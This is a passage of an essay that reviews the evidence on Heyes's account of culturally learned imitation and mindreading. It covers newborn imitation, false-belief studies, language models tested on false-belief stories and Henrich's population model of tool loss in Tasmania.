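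Heyes expects this failure because the links she proposes connect the sight of a particular body part to the movement of that part. The failure is evidence against the idea that people store what they see in a form that any body part can use. But it is weaker evidence about where the mechanism comes from, because genes could also have produced a mechanism that works separately for each body part.

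### The dispute over newborns

Babies a few days old have had almost no chance to see a face move in step with their own. If they can copy a range of facial expressions, Heyes's theory is wrong, at least about how imitation begins.

*Enactivism and neonatal imitation*, a later review of the debate, describes how Meltzoff and Moore ran one of their 1977 experiments. An adult first showed each baby a still face for 90 seconds. The adult then stuck out their tongue, opened their mouth or pushed out their lips, four times in 15 seconds, and gave the baby 20 seconds to respond. Six judges who did not know which gesture the baby had seen watched the videos and ranked the gestures by how likely the baby was to be imitating each one. The first study had only six infants. Meltzoff later reported imitation in babies as young as 42 minutes, but other laboratories had mixed results when they tried to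 replicate the effect.

Oostenbroek, Suddendorf and colleagues ran a much larger test in *Comprehensive Longitudinal Study Challenges the Existence of Neonatal Imitation in Humans* (2016). They recruited 106 infants and tested them at one, three, six and nine weeks of age. At each visit, the infants saw 11 displays for up to a minute each. Nine were behaviours that the researchers looked for in the babies: four facial expressions or movements, two hand movements and three sounds. The other two were a spoon poking through a tube, which resembled a tongue, and a box opening, which resembled a mouth. The main analysis used the 64 infants with enough usable data.

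The infants did not reliably imitate any of the nine gestures. The closest case was tongue protrusion, which has the most support in earlier research. They stuck out their tongues more often when they saw an adult do it than when they saw objects, hand movements or an adult making sounds. But they stuck them out about as often when the adult opened her mouth, smiled or looked sad.

With fewer comparison gestures, the study could have reached the opposite conclusion. Many earlier experiments compared tongue protrusion only with mouth opening. When Oostenbroek and colleagues made the same comparison, they found apparent imitation at one week and at nine weeks, but they found none at any age when they compared tongue protrusion with the happy face instead.

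Meltzoff and 12 other researchers replied in *Re-examination of Oostenbroek et al. (2016)*, listing 11 flaws that they thought had biased the study towards finding no imitation. Eleven displays in a row would tire a newborn. The experimenter balanced the babies on her lap instead of securing them in a padded seat, and some of them were drowsy. Newborns cannot produce some of the sounds, including the vowel "ee". The babies also saw each gesture for at most 30 seconds. An earlier review had found imitation in every study that showed a gesture for at least 60 seconds, but in only 31% of those that showed it for 40 seconds or less.

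Meltzoff and colleagues also reanalysed the data, comparing babies' responses to tongue protrusion with the average of their responses to the ten other displays. At all four ages, babies stuck out their tongues significantly more after seeing tongue protrusion. The effects were small to moderate, between 0.24 and 0.40 standard deviations. They argued that Oostenbroek and colleagues had set an unreasonable standard by requiring a significant difference from all ten displays. If each comparison has an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, only about eight of the ten would be expected to show it.

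This criticism of the standard is fair, but averaging creates a different problem. Babies might stick out their tongues at any interesting silent face, in which case the objects and hand movements would lower the average. The three displays that did not differ from tongue protrusion in the main analysis were all silent faces, a pattern that fits this explanation better than it fits chance. The follow-up paper *Individual differences in neonatal "imitation" fail to predict early social cognitive behaviour* (2020) calls the reanalysis statistically liberal and notes that its method was chosen after the data were seen. It also found that babies' scores did not predict their later social behaviour, though one might expect them to if newborn imitation were the foundation of social understanding.

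In *Does neonatal imitation exist?*, Davis, Redshaw and colleagues combined 336 results from 26 papers. On average, babies did imitate, with a fairly large effect of 0.68 standard deviations, but the results varied widely between studies. They tested 13 features of the studies' methods that earlier reviews had considered important, such as how long babies saw a gesture, how many gestures they saw and whether they sat in a padded seat. None of these explained the variation, but which laboratory ran the study did. Six of 16 research groups consistently found imitation, and the rest did not. Small, imprecise studies also tended to report the largest effects, a sign that journals or researchers had left null results unpublished.

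Davis and colleagues suggest that either the successful laboratories share an important technique that nobody has identified, or newborns do not imitate and the positive results may come from choices those laboratories make in collecting and analysing data. The team is not neutral, since it includes most of the researchers behind the 2016 study. With only 26 papers, its tests could also have missed a modest effect of any one method. Over half of the studies did not report whether babies had seen the experimenter's face beforehand, which Meltzoff considers important. Still, the reply to the 2016 study relied on several features that turned out not to explain the differing results.

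Researchers have continued to report imitation in newborns. In *Positive evidence for neonatal imitation*, Nagy, Pilling and colleagues (2019) tested 42 newborns in their first three days and reported that the babies copied tongue, head and finger movements. They point out that most studies with null results tested babies more than a week old. Davis and colleagues criticise the experiment because it had no fixed rule for when to stop showing a gesture, so an experimenter might unconsciously stop once the baby had produced a match.

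Koenig-Zores, Davy-Monteil and colleagues (2021), in *Very preterm infants displayed similar imitation skills to full-term infants*, tested babies born at 27 to 33 weeks when they reached their due dates. These babies had spent weeks longer outside the womb than the full-term babies but did about as well. If both groups were really imitating, this favours maturation over experience, though the preterm babies spent those extra weeks in hospital, where social contact is unusual.

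More recently, Simsir, Engur and Yılmaz tested 23 babies born slightly early and 27 born at term, all within 72 hours of birth. Judges scored the responses without knowing which gesture the babies had seen. Both groups stuck out their tongues more often when an adult did so. But the experiment concentrated on tongue protrusion and mouth opening. Oostenbroek and colleagues also found a positive result with these two gestures, but it disappeared when they added other facial expressions.

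Newborns may also stick out their tongues for reasons unrelated to imitation. *Faces and Voices Processing in Human and Primate Brains* favours the proposal that their tongue and mouth movements are repetitive actions connected with the development of swallowing and breathing. It notes that apparent tongue imitation fades by about the end of the second month in both humans and chimpanzees. However, the reanalysis by Meltzoff and colleagues found the largest effect at nine weeks, which does not fit this pattern well.

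Newborns may therefore have a special response to the sight of a tongue, but there is little reliable evidence that they can copy a range of gestures. Davis and colleagues recommend a large experiment that both sides design together, which could settle the question. For now, the evidence from newborns only weakly supports an inborn mechanism for matching facial gestures in general.

### Does experience build imitation or only change it?

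An inability to imitate at birth would not prove that children learn to imitate, because an inherited mechanism may mature months later. The training experiments do not prove it either, because most of the evidence comes from adults who could already imitate. Genes might provide the original links between seeing and doing, which learning could then revise. The literacy courses for adults who already read a little had the same limitation.

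Heyes accepts that the experiments do not logically exclude an inborn device. She replies that scientists choose the theory that best explains the evidence, and that hers predicts these results exactly, while the instinct theory cannot easily explain them. This is a reasonable argument against a rigid device, because natural selection would be unlikely to produce a mechanism for faithful copying that brief training could reverse. The argument is weaker against a flexible device, which could also adjust to new experience. The people in the finger experiment might also have learned a new response that overrode the old one without erasing it.

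Evidence from development is more relevant. Heyes cites a study by de Klerk, Lamy-Yang and Southgate, who recorded activity in the mouth and eyebrow muscles of four-month-olds as they watched facial movements. Infants whose mothers imitated their faces more often showed more activity in the matching muscles, but this did not predict how much infants copied hand movements. If the link were due to the baby's general sociability, or to genes for copying that mother and child share, it would probably have appeared for hand movements too. The study shows only a correlation, though, and babies who respond more with their faces may lead their mothers to imitate them more. A stronger test would be to have randomly chosen parents imitate one particular expression, and then see whether their babies became better at copying that expression than others.

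Chimpanzees raised by humans copy actions on objects better than those raised by their own mothers, and in one study they did as well as children aged 18 to 30 months. Rearing can therefore greatly improve imitation in a species that otherwise shows little of it. Engineers have trained robots and other artificial systems to imitate through associative learning, which shows that such learning can be enough to produce imitation, though not that children rely on it.

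Heyes also has to show that imitation is culturally inherited as well as learned. In her terms, a baby that learns to copy hand movements by watching its own hands is relying on nurture, not culture. Her case for cultural inheritance is stronger for facial expressions and whole-body movements, where people learn to link seeing a movement with making it through parents, rituals and games. If she is right, people in societies with different practices should be good at copying different movements. She acknowledges that it is still hard to measure how skill at imitation varies between people and between cultures, so the evidence that would best support this part of the theory is missing.

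### Gestures and tools

Many researchers have thought imitation matters because it lets people pass on technology accurately. Tennie and colleagues, for instance, argue that other apes do not copy the form of actions, and that this limits how much their tools can improve. Heyes thinks imitation matters more for gestures and rituals.

Archaeologists take teardrop-shaped stone hand axes as early evidence of cumulative culture. Learning to make one takes hundreds of hours of practice. Success depends on the properties of the stone and on where, in what direction and how hard the maker strikes it, so copying someone's arm movements exactly would be of little use. Caldwell and Millen found something similar when they asked successive groups to build the tallest tower they could out of raw spaghetti. The towers improved as much when newcomers saw only the previous group's finished tower as when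 they watched it being built.

People can see fairly clearly from a spaghetti tower how someone made it, but this isn't true of every product. Many communities in Africa and South America cut, soak and dry cassava in a particular order to remove cyanide, and nobody could work out the whole procedure from the finished food. But someone who learns to soak cassava by watching a cook does not have to hold the bowl as the cook does. People may need to copy the steps of a technique to transmit it accurately, without needing to imitate body movements.

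A gesture's meaning depends on the form of the movement. The "okay" sign works only if the thumb and forefinger touch, and in Western cultures lowered eyebrows suggest doubt while raised ones suggest surprise. Heyes proposes that shared gestures and rituals helped members of a group cooperate, and that this cooperation made it safer to spend years teaching others or to depend on specialists. Imitation would then have contributed to technology indirectly.

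The evidence for this last step is only suggestive. Adults often unconsciously copy the gestures of people they are talking to, and this increases liking and trust, but the timing of the movements may matter more than their similarity. Children are more likely than other apes to copy pointless actions, such as waving a stick before using it to open a box. This suggests that children care about doing things the way other people do, but researchers do not know whether children inherit this motive genetically or acquire it because adults reward copying.

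## Whether children learn mindreading from others

Children who learn about beliefs from other people have to learn about something nobody can see, unlike the movements they copy when learning to imitate. Heyes thinks they do this mainly through conversation. Other psychologists think that children inherit the concept of belief or work it out for themselves.

### The false-belief test

Maxi puts some chocolate in a cupboard and goes out. While he is away, his mother moves it to another cupboard. Where will Maxi look when he comes back?

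In 1983, Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner published the results of asking children this question. Begby (2023), in *Theory of mind deficits in language delayed deaf subjects*, reports that no child aged three to four reliably passed, while 57% of those aged four to six and 86% of those aged six to nine did. Children who fail typically say that Maxi will look where the chocolate really is.

The belief has to be false because a child can predict what a well-informed person will do without thinking about beliefs. If Maxi had seen his mother move the chocolate, the child would only need to know where it was to predict where he would look. The philosopher Daniel Dennett and others made this point in 1978, in response to claims that chimpanzees understood people's intentions and beliefs.

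*Meta-Analysis of Theory-of-Mind Development* (Wellman, Cross and Watson, 2001) combined 178 studies and found a similar shift during the preschool years in several countries. The exact age depends on the test. Medical Xpress' *How to pass the false-belief task before your fourth birthday* (2012) describes an experiment in which 22.7% of three-year-olds passed a standard test, but 80% passed a version that made it easier to keep track of the character's point of view. Failing the standard test is therefore weak evidence that a three-year-old doesn't know that people can be wrong.

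### Four accounts of where the ability comes from

On one account, people genetically inherit a module, a mechanism specialised for thinking about minds. Its supporters point to a 1985 study that used dolls to act out a story like Maxi's. Only 20% of autistic children passed, although their average age was nearly 12. Children with Down's syndrome did as well as typically developing children, despite generally having lower non-verbal IQs than the autistic group. This suggests that mindreading can be impaired separately from general intelligence, but dyslexia shows that the same is true of reading, which is a learned skill.

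According to simulation theory, children understand other minds mainly through introspection. A child notices its own beliefs and desires, imagines being in another person's position, and assumes that person thinks what it would think there. According to theory-theory, the child is more like a scientist, starting with simple ideas about why people act and revising them when people do something unexpected. One such early idea is that people go to wherever the things they want are.

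Heyes and the neuroscientist Chris Frith (2014), in *The Cultural Evolution of Mind Reading*, propose that children learn mindreading through instruction, much as they learn to read print. Mothers talk to young children about wants and feelings before they talk much about beliefs and knowledge, just as teachers start with easy words. Mothers also explain behaviour, for example by saying that a boy is smiling because he is happy and that he is happy because he is playing with a puppy. Children who hear more of these explanations tend to do better on tests of mindreading. Heyes thinks that children learn the basics from their parents and later develop the skill by talking with peers and reading fiction.

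These accounts overlap, because a module could need conversation to mature, and a child who forms and tests theories about minds could use what adults say as evidence. Their predictions differ most clearly for a person with a normal brain and a full social life who hears little or nothing about minds.

### The Nicaraguan signers

Nicaragua had no schools for deaf children until the late 1970s, and most of these children grew up without a language. In 1977 the authorities began busing them to a school in Managua. Its teachers tried to teach them to lip-read and to fingerspell Spanish words, with little success. But in the playground the children developed a sign language, and each new intake learned it from older pupils and enriched it. Signs for mental states such as thinking and knowing appeared fairly late. The first cohort remained fluent in the early version but often did not pick up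 what younger signers added.

*Language promotes false-belief understanding* (Pyers and Senghas, 2009) compared members of this first cohort, by then adults, with members of a second cohort about ten years younger. The study included fewer than 20 signers. Scientific American's *Ability to Guess Others' Thoughts Tied to Language Proficiency* describes the test, which required little language. Signers saw pictures in which two boys put a toy under a bed, then one boy left and the other moved the toy. The signers completed the story by choosing a picture in which the boy who had left looked either under the bed or in the new place.

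The older signers used few signs for mental states and generally failed the test. The younger ones used more of these signs and did better. Over the next two years, the signers whose language developed also improved at understanding false beliefs.

The older cohort's lower score is hard to explain if introspection is enough to learn mindreading. These adults had held beliefs all their lives and had often discovered that some were wrong. They had also watched other people make mistakes for about 25 years, which should have given them ample evidence if children learn about minds the way scientists learn about the world. If either method worked without much help from language, the adults should have done at least as well as the teenagers. A module that matures with age would also have had more time to develop in the adults.

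A theory-theorist can reply that what other people tell a child is part of the child's evidence, so the result counts only against the view that children work out mindreading alone. Pyers herself suggests that an implicit understanding of other people's beliefs develops early, and that advanced language lets people use this understanding productively but does not create it.

The comparison also cannot show which part of language matters. The second cohort had more words for mental states, but its language was also more developed in general, and richer conversation could have helped in other ways. Another study of deaf Nicaraguans, which Begby discusses, found that people who first encountered sign language after about age ten still had difficulty with false-belief tests even when their signing had caught up. But these late learners could refer to mental states when retelling a cartoon, so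 the tests may have missed some of what they understood.

### Homesigners and unschooled adults

A later experiment in Nicaragua strengthens the case against introspection but also raises doubts about the test. In *Visible Social Interactions Do Not Support the Development of False Belief Understanding*, Gagne and Coppola gave participants a matchbox and asked them to match it with one of several objects. People most naturally chose something to light, such as a candle. They then opened the box and found a key. A second person came in, pretending not to know about the key, and the participants had to predict which object this person would choose. They earned a little money for each correct prediction.

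None of the four adult homesigners predicted that the newcomer would be fooled, though the same box had fooled them earlier in the session. They expected the newcomer to match the box with a padlock or a lockbox. They also failed a similar test with fake cookies. They consistently gave the answer that fitted what they themselves now knew, so they had not simply misunderstood the procedure or forgotten the key. They could also identify what another person saw from across a table and remember what a photograph showed after the scene had changed, so their difficulty seemed specific to beliefs.

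However, hearing adults who had spoken Spanish from birth but had little or no schooling did not do very well either. Only three of eight passed the matchbox test, and four of eight passed the cookie test. It is hard to believe that most of these adults did not know that people can be mistaken. Gagne and Coppola suggest that schooling may help, and that people who spend most of their time with familiar company may get less practice working out what others think.

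The experiment also weakens the evidence for improvement. Of six first-cohort signers, three passed the cookie test and one passed the matchbox test. Five of the six had taken the same kind of test about ten years earlier and had not improved since. Gagne and Coppola note that the gains in the two-year study fell short of a perfect score and did not appear on every type of false-belief test. The difference between the cohorts is therefore better evidence for the role of language than the improvement at retest is.

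Begby doubts that low scores show poor social understanding. When someone tells a friend who is searching for his glasses that he was wearing them when he left the room, the speaker seems to grasp that the friend lacks this information. Deaf people who learned language late constantly coordinate with others in this way, and Begby thinks these observations should count for at least as much as an artificial test. This is a good reason not to describe homesigners as blind to other minds. But many everyday exchanges require only knowing what someone has or has not seen, which the homesigners could do, rather than predicting what someone will do because of a false belief.

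Evidence from other countries also suggests that language matters, though the findings are mixed. In a 1995 study, 65% of deaf children aged 8 to 13 from hearing families failed a test like Maxi's. But deaf children who grow up with signing parents develop at about the same rate as hearing children. Gagne, Goico and colleagues (2018), in *False belief understanding requires language experience, but its precursor abilities do not*, studied 35 deaf young people in Peru and found that language experience predicted one measure of false-belief understanding but not another. *Deafness, Hearing Loss and the Development of Mental State Reasoning Skills* describes a study of deaf young adults in which neither signing ability nor the age at which they learned to sign predicted their scores. That study used harder tests, such as recognising a double bluff, and its written format may have disadvantaged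 some participants.

### Twins, Samoa and training

If genes explained why some children are better at mindreading than others, identical twins should be more alike in this ability than fraternal twins, who share about half as much of the genetic variation between people. Claire Hughes and colleagues tested this in 2005 with 1,116 pairs of British five-year-olds. Twins' scores correlated at 0.53 in both identical and fraternal pairs. Differences between the children therefore came mainly from their environments, including influences that twins shared.

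This is strong evidence about differences between children, but not about where the ability comes from. Genes are why people have ten fingers, yet most differences in that number are due to accidents. Likewise, nearly every child could have a genetically inherited mechanism for mindreading, while family conversation affects how soon each child passes the test.

Comparisons between societies have a similar limitation. Andreas Mayer and Birgit Träuble (2013) tested more than 300 children in Samoa, where people tend to discourage speculation about what others are thinking. Most children did not pass the test until about the age of eight, several years later than usual in Europe and North America, and some aged ten or older still failed. The delay fits Heyes's view that children learn mindreading from talk about minds. But the same custom might make children reluctant to answer a stranger's questions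 about someone's thoughts, even if they know the answer.

Training experiments come closer to testing what causes improvement. In *The role of language in the development of false belief understanding* (2003), Lohmann and Tomasello gave three-year-olds three training sessions. Some children talked with an adult about the two ways of seeing deceptive objects, which looked like one thing but were another. Others practised sentences about what people thought or said, without deceptive objects. Both groups got better at understanding false beliefs. Children who had the same surprising experiences with the deceptive objects, but without such talk, did not improve. This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that surprise alone leads children to revise their theories.

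Sentences like "Miriam said that she baked the bread" are of special interest because their grammar can separate a person's view from reality. The sentence can be true even if Miriam did no baking. Linguists call the part after "said" a complement. If a woman says she has found her slipper, but it is really a mouse, three-year-olds tend to answer "a mouse" when asked what she *said* she found. De Villiers and de Villiers (2025), in *The contributions of language and inhibitory control to false belief reasoning*, followed 258 children aged three to five for several months. At the start, vocabulary, understanding of complements and the ability to suppress an impulsive answer contributed to success on false-belief tests. By the end, understanding complements was the main direct influence.

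Mastering complements is probably helpful rather than essential. Studies of children learning Cantonese, which barely marks complements, have not found that children must master them before understanding false beliefs. UC Irvine's *Language & Cognition* (2012), a set of lecture notes, describes an experiment in which practice on false-belief tests alone improved children's scores on those tests.

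In *The relationship between parental mental-state language and 2.5-year-olds’ performance*, Roby and Scott (2018) discuss work in which researchers trained parents to talk with their children about past events in more detail, and the children later did better on false-belief tests.

As with the imitation experiments, the training may only have improved an existing ability, because the children already spoke a language and had heard people talk about minds. Westra (2016), in *Pragmatic Development and the False Belief Task*, uses this possibility to defend an innate mechanism. Adults rarely discuss beliefs with small children, so a three-year-old who hears "Where will Maxi look?" may take it as a request to help find the chocolate. Conversation about beliefs would then teach the child what the question means. This account can explain the training results, but it has more trouble explaining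 the results of the Nicaraguan picture test, which required very little understanding of spoken or signed questions.

### Infants and apes

The best evidence against Heyes's account would be mindreading in creatures that have had little or no chance to learn it from conversation. In 2005 Kristine Onishi and Renée Baillargeon reported such evidence from 15-month-old infants.

In this type of experiment, an infant watches a woman hide a toy in a green box and then, on later trials, reach into the box as if to get it. While she is away, the toy moves to a yellow box. When she returns, infants look longer if she reaches into the yellow box, where the toy is, than if she reaches into the green one. Infants tend to look longer at surprising events, so they seem to have expected her to act on her false belief. In another condition, the toy moves to the yellow box while she is watching and returns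 to the green box after she leaves. Infants then look longer when she reaches into the green box. Other experiments measure whether young children look in advance at where a mistaken person will search, or whether they help such a person appropriately.

Many of these results have been hard to repeat. In 2018 Louisa Kulke and colleagues replicated only one of four tests of anticipatory looking. In 2021 two laboratories failed to repeat a well-known 2007 experiment with two-year-olds, even though two of the original researchers took part. De Villiers and de Villiers note that journals do not publish many failures, so the full record is probably worse than the published one.

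ManyBabies, an international collaboration of infancy laboratories, designed a much larger study of anticipatory looking. The collaboration started with a simpler question than false belief, which was whether toddlers of 18 to 27 months, and adults, look ahead differently depending on whether a character knows where something has gone. This comparison is a useful check on the method, but a positive result would show only that toddlers keep track of who has seen what, which the Nicaraguan homesigners could also do.

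Tests of whether great apes understand false beliefs have given mixed results. In 1999 Josep Call and Michael Tomasello gave apes and children a non-verbal test in which a mistaken helper pointed to the wrong container. Five-year-olds passed but the apes failed, even though the apes had passed control tests of each skill the task required. In 2016 Christopher Krupenye, Fumihiro Kano and colleagues tracked apes' eyes as they watched films in which a person in an ape costume hid from a man. The apes tended to look first at the place where the man wrongly believed the costumed person was.

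More recent studies test related abilities. In 2025 Luke Townrow and Krupenye reported that three bonobos pointed to a hidden treat more often, and sooner, when their human partner had not seen where it was. The bonobos apparently adjusted to their partner's ignorance, which is different from recognizing a false belief. In 2026 Amalia Bastos and Krupenye reported on Kanzi, a bonobo that people had taught to communicate with symbols. An experimenter pretended to pour juice into two empty cups, then pretended to empty one of them. When asked where the juice was, Kanzi chose the other cup about two times in three. Thinking about Maxi's belief also requires keeping an imagined situation apart from the real one, but Kanzi did not have to attribute the imagined situation to anyone. His upbringing also makes him a poor example of an ape without human culture.

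### Three readings of the early evidence

If at least some of the infant and ape results are real, one interpretation is the continuity reading, which holds that infants already understand beliefs much as adults do. On this reading, children fail Maxi's test until about four because it also requires them to understand a question, remember the story and resist pointing to the real location. If that is right, children cannot get the concept of belief from conversation.

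Ian Apperly and Stephen Butterfill propose two systems for mindreading. An early, efficient one "registers" where a person last encountered an object and uses this to predict where the person will go. A slower one develops later and represents beliefs in full, including how a person understands an object and how one belief affects another. Heyes could accept something like this if the later system turned out to be a gadget.

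Heyes prefers a third reading, submentalizing, in which general processes such as attention and memory produce behaviour that looks like mindreading. Infants may pay more attention when a person is present, and so remember best the last place they saw the woman and the toy together. That memory would produce the right expectation in both conditions of the box experiment without any idea of what she believed. The simplest version of submentalizing, that infants are surprised by any reach they have not seen before, does not fit the results. The woman had always reached into the green box in both conditions, yet infants expected her to reach into the yellow one when she had last seen the toy there.

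Several kinds of experiment could distinguish these readings. Apperly and Butterfill predict that infants should fail when a person is wrong about what an object is rather than where it is, because registration does not cover such errors. If infants reliably passed, continuity would be more plausible. To test submentalizing, researchers can keep what the observer sees the same and change only what the observer knows about the other person's view. Kano and colleagues did this with apes in 2019. Some apes had previously looked through a barrier that was transparent close up, while others had found a similar-looking barrier opaque. All the apes then watched a film in which an object moved while a man was behind such a barrier. Only the apes that had found it opaque looked where he would go if he had missed the move.

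Simple attention to the film cannot explain that difference, because both groups saw the same film. The apes may have relied on a rule such as "someone who cannot see a move will search in the old place", which does not require a full concept of belief. But the result is hard to reconcile with the strongest form of the submentalizing account, and it suggests that animals can use their own experience to anticipate what others will do. Independent replication would be valuable.

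The continuity reading also predicts that infants who do well on early tests will do well on later ones. De Villiers and de Villiers mention one study that followed 19 children and linked their anticipatory looking at about ten months to their performance on false-belief tests at four and a half. However, when preschool children take both kinds of test, their scores do not consistently correlate.

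The early evidence is still too unreliable to overturn the idea that children learn to reason explicitly about beliefs through conversation. But it makes it less likely that they start with only general learning and an interest in faces.

### Can a language model learn it from text?

Language models offer a different kind of test, because a model trained only to predict text has no social life and no genes for mindreading. If it can predict what a character with a false belief will do, then text contains enough information for a sufficiently powerful learner to make that prediction. In Heyes's terms, this would be evidence for a wealth of the stimulus.

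Sean Trott and colleagues (2023), in *Do Large Language Models Know What Humans Know?*, gave stories like Maxi's to GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, and to people. They varied whether the character had seen the object move and how the story mentioned each location. GPT-3 chose correctly 74.5% of the time and people 82.7%. The model's predictions changed with what the character knew, but less than people's answers did. The model's word probabilities accounted for part of the pattern in people's answers, but what the character knew had a further effect that those probabilities didn't explain.

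GPT-3 is now obsolete, and standard false-belief stories are no longer hard for leading models. In 2024 James Strachan and colleagues found that GPT-4, like the people they tested, made almost no errors on them. In 2023, however, Tomer Ullman showed that models of that period could fail when such stories were changed slightly, for example by making a container transparent so that the character could see inside. Later models may handle those particular changes, but the experiment showed that a correct answer to a familiar story could come from something narrower than reasoning about beliefs.

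For questions about children, the best current evidence comes from models that researchers can inspect rather than from the most capable ones. In *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026), Trott and colleagues repeated their experiment on 41 models with downloadable weights. About a third were sensitive to what the character knew, and larger models were more sensitive, but none fully accounted for the sensitivity people showed. Both people and models were also more inclined to attribute a false belief when a sentence said that a character "thinks" something than when it described where the character went to look. The size of this bias in people was within the range found in the models, so people could have picked it up from patterns in language.

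Many of these models were far smaller than leading systems, so the results do not set a limit on what can be learned from text. They also do not show how children learn. A child hears perhaps tens of millions of words by the age of five, whereas developers train large models on trillions, including psychology papers that print the false-belief test with its answer. Developers usually train commercial models further on human judgements and worked examples, so the success of these models is even weaker evidence of what exposure to language alone can teach. The text was also written by people who could already read minds, so a model trained on it is itself learning from human culture.

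A model's success cannot show that language is necessary, either, because other experiences might teach a child the same thing. The deaf signers provide better evidence on that question. But researchers could use models for an experiment that would be unethical with children. They could train many small models from scratch on as much speech as a young child hears, removing mental-state words from some models' training data and complements from others'. If the models could predict what Maxi would do only when their training data included talk about thoughts, this would show which parts of conversation carry the information that Heyes's account requires.

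## Tool loss in Tasmania and the effect of population size

According to the theory of the collective brain, a population can lose a skill when there are too few people to learn it from, even if its members are as clever as before. Henrich's main example is Tasmania, where people stopped making certain tools after rising seas separated them from Australia. In *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (2004), Henrich used the case to introduce a mathematical model of how skill depends on the number of learners. Critics dispute both the model and the archaeology.

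People reached Tasmania on foot about 34,000 years ago. The sea flooded the land bridge to the mainland between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago, eventually leaving a strait about 200 kilometres wide. When Europeans arrived, the island had perhaps 4,000 people, who had been out of contact with the mainland for some ten thousand years. Their descendants, today's Aboriginal Tasmanians, survived the violence and disease that colonisation brought.

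### The record as Henrich presents it

Henrich puts the Tasmanian toolkit at about 24 items. Men hunted with one-piece spears, stones and throwing clubs. Women dived for crustaceans in cold water, and Henrich knows of no other cold-climate foragers who used this technique. Across the strait, Aboriginal Australians had almost all the same tools and, he writes, hundreds more, including spear-throwers, boomerangs, several types of net and multi-pronged fishing spears.

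Tasmanians were making bone tools at least 18,000 years ago. At Rocky Cape, in the north-west, archaeologists found three stone tools for every bone tool in layers about 7,000 years old, and 15 for every bone tool in layers about 4,000 years old. By about 3,500 years ago bone tools had disappeared. Fish apparently once supplied about a fifth of the meat people ate, second only to seals, but fish bones became rarer from about 5,000 years ago and were gone by 3,800 years ago. European visitors wrote that Tasmanians refused fish with disgust.

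Henrich thinks Tasmanians also lost the ability to make warm clothing. People in southern Australia wore snug possum-skin cloaks, while Tasmanians draped wallaby skins over their shoulders and protected the rest of their bodies with grease or ochre. Wear marks suggest that people used some of the lost bone tools to make clothes.

Tasmanian stone tools became smaller and finer over the same period, and people brought the stone from further away, so the decline was not general. The archaeologist Rhys Jones, who first proposed that Tasmanian technology had declined, wrote of a "slow strangulation of the mind". Henrich rejects this idea and assumes that all human groups have the same cognitive abilities.

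Some archaeologists think Tasmanians gave up fishing and warm clothes because these were no longer worth the effort. Henrich replies that people in similar places kept them. In Tierra del Fuego, at the cold southern tip of South America, the Yahgan and Ona lived on seals, shellfish, birds and land animals, like the Tasmanians. But they had bows, nets, barbed spears and sewn clothes, and they used seven tools and 14 steps to make a bone-tipped arrow. Tierra del Fuego had at least twice as many people as Tasmania, and its people stayed in contact with larger groups to the north.

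### How the model works

Suppose *N* people practise a skill such as making nets, and *z* measures each person's skill. In every generation, all the learners try to copy the most skilled person in the generation before.

Learners copy the expert imperfectly, and their results follow a Gumbel distribution, which looks like a bell curve with a long upper tail. The most common result falls short of the expert's skill by an amount α, which is large when a skill is hard to copy. The spread of the results is β, which is large when people who watch the same expert learn very different techniques. The long upper tail makes the average result slightly better than the most common one, so the average shortfall is α − 0.577β. A few learners surpass the expert through luck or experiment.

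The change in the population's average skill from one generation to the next has two parts:

1. The best of *N* people is expected to be better than the average person by β ln *N*, where ln is the natural logarithm. Copying the best therefore raises the average by this amount.
2. Imperfect copying lowers the average by α − 0.577β.

Subtracting the loss from the gain gives Henrich's equation, in which Δz̄ is the change in average skill:

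Δz̄ = −α + β(0.577 + ln *N*)

Skill improves when Δz̄ is above zero, which requires

*N* > e^(α/β − 0.577)

The number of learners a skill needs therefore depends on the ratio α/β, which Henrich uses to measure the skill's complexity. The table shows what happens to four skills when the number of learners falls from 4,000 to 1,000.

| α/β | Learners needed | Change per generation with 4,000 learners | Change per generation with 1,000 learners |
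|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 83 | +3.87β | +2.48β |
| 7 | 616 | +1.87β | +0.48β |
| 8 | 1,674 | +0.87β | −0.52β |
| 9 | 4,550 | −0.13β | −1.52β |

A skill with a ratio of 8 improves with 4,000 learners but declines with 1,000. A skill with a ratio of 5 improves in both cases, though more slowly in the smaller population. Henrich uses this difference to explain why Tasmanian stone tools could improve while other technologies disappeared. His own example uses ratios of 7 and 9. He describes the harder skill, with a ratio of 9, as improving slowly with 4,000 learners, but his equation gives a slight decline.

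*N* is the effective population size, the number of learners who interact. Henrich starts from 4,000 Tasmanians, excludes children, and assumes that men and women learned different skills, which leaves about 1,000 learners for each skill. Excluding older people, who rarely take up new practices, reduces this to 800. Before the sea rose, *N* would also have included mainland people in contact with Tasmanians.

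The model also explains why nobody revived the lost technologies. A gifted person might reinvent a good fishing net, but if too few people copied it, the skill would decay again over later generations and might leave no trace for archaeologists. A rival explanation is cultural drift, in which a small population loses a practice by chance, for example when the few people who know it die young. Henrich objects that people should eventually have reinvented something as useful as fishing, and that chance would not selectively remove the most complex skills.

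### Diminishing returns to numbers

Because *N* enters the equation through a logarithm, each additional learner adds less than the one before. Near the top of a Gumbel distribution, people who are better by a further β are about 2.7 times as rare, so a population must be about 2.7 times as large for its expected best member to be better by β. Doubling the number of learners adds 0.69β to the gain in each generation, whether from 1,000 to 2,000 or from one million to two million.

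A small improvement in copying can have the same effect as a large increase in the number of learners. When 1,000 people practise a skill with a ratio of 8, they could stop its decline either by reducing α by about 6%, perhaps through more patient teaching, or by adding 67% more learners.

The logarithm also limits what a fall in population can explain. A drop from 4,000 learners to 1,000 turns improvement into decline only for skills whose ratio of α to β is between about 7.5 and 8.9. Easier skills keep improving, and harder ones were already declining. The range would be wider if Tasmanians had once belonged to a much larger mainland network. Henrich hoped that archaeologists would measure α and β by experiment, but nobody has done so for any Tasmanian tool, so there is no independent evidence that the lost skills fell within the range.

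In the basic model, skill rises or falls indefinitely. Mesoudi's online tutorial *Model 9*, which simulates the model step by step, suggests a more realistic version in which α increases as skill improves, because advanced techniques are harder to copy. Improvement stops once copying losses cancel the gains. A larger population settles at a higher level of skill, but that level still rises only with the logarithm of population size.

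Under other assumptions, population size can have a much larger effect. *Greater than the sum of its parts* models separate populations that develop their own inventions and occasionally exchange migrants, who combine inventions from both places. The number of cultural traits then grows as a power of population size rather than as its logarithm, so small changes in population have disproportionate effects. Henrich's model covers the improvement of a single skill and leaves out recombination, which he and Muthukrishna later treated as a main source of innovation. His logarithm therefore describes one process within a collective brain, and the group's culture as a whole may grow faster with population size.

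### Does everyone copy the best?

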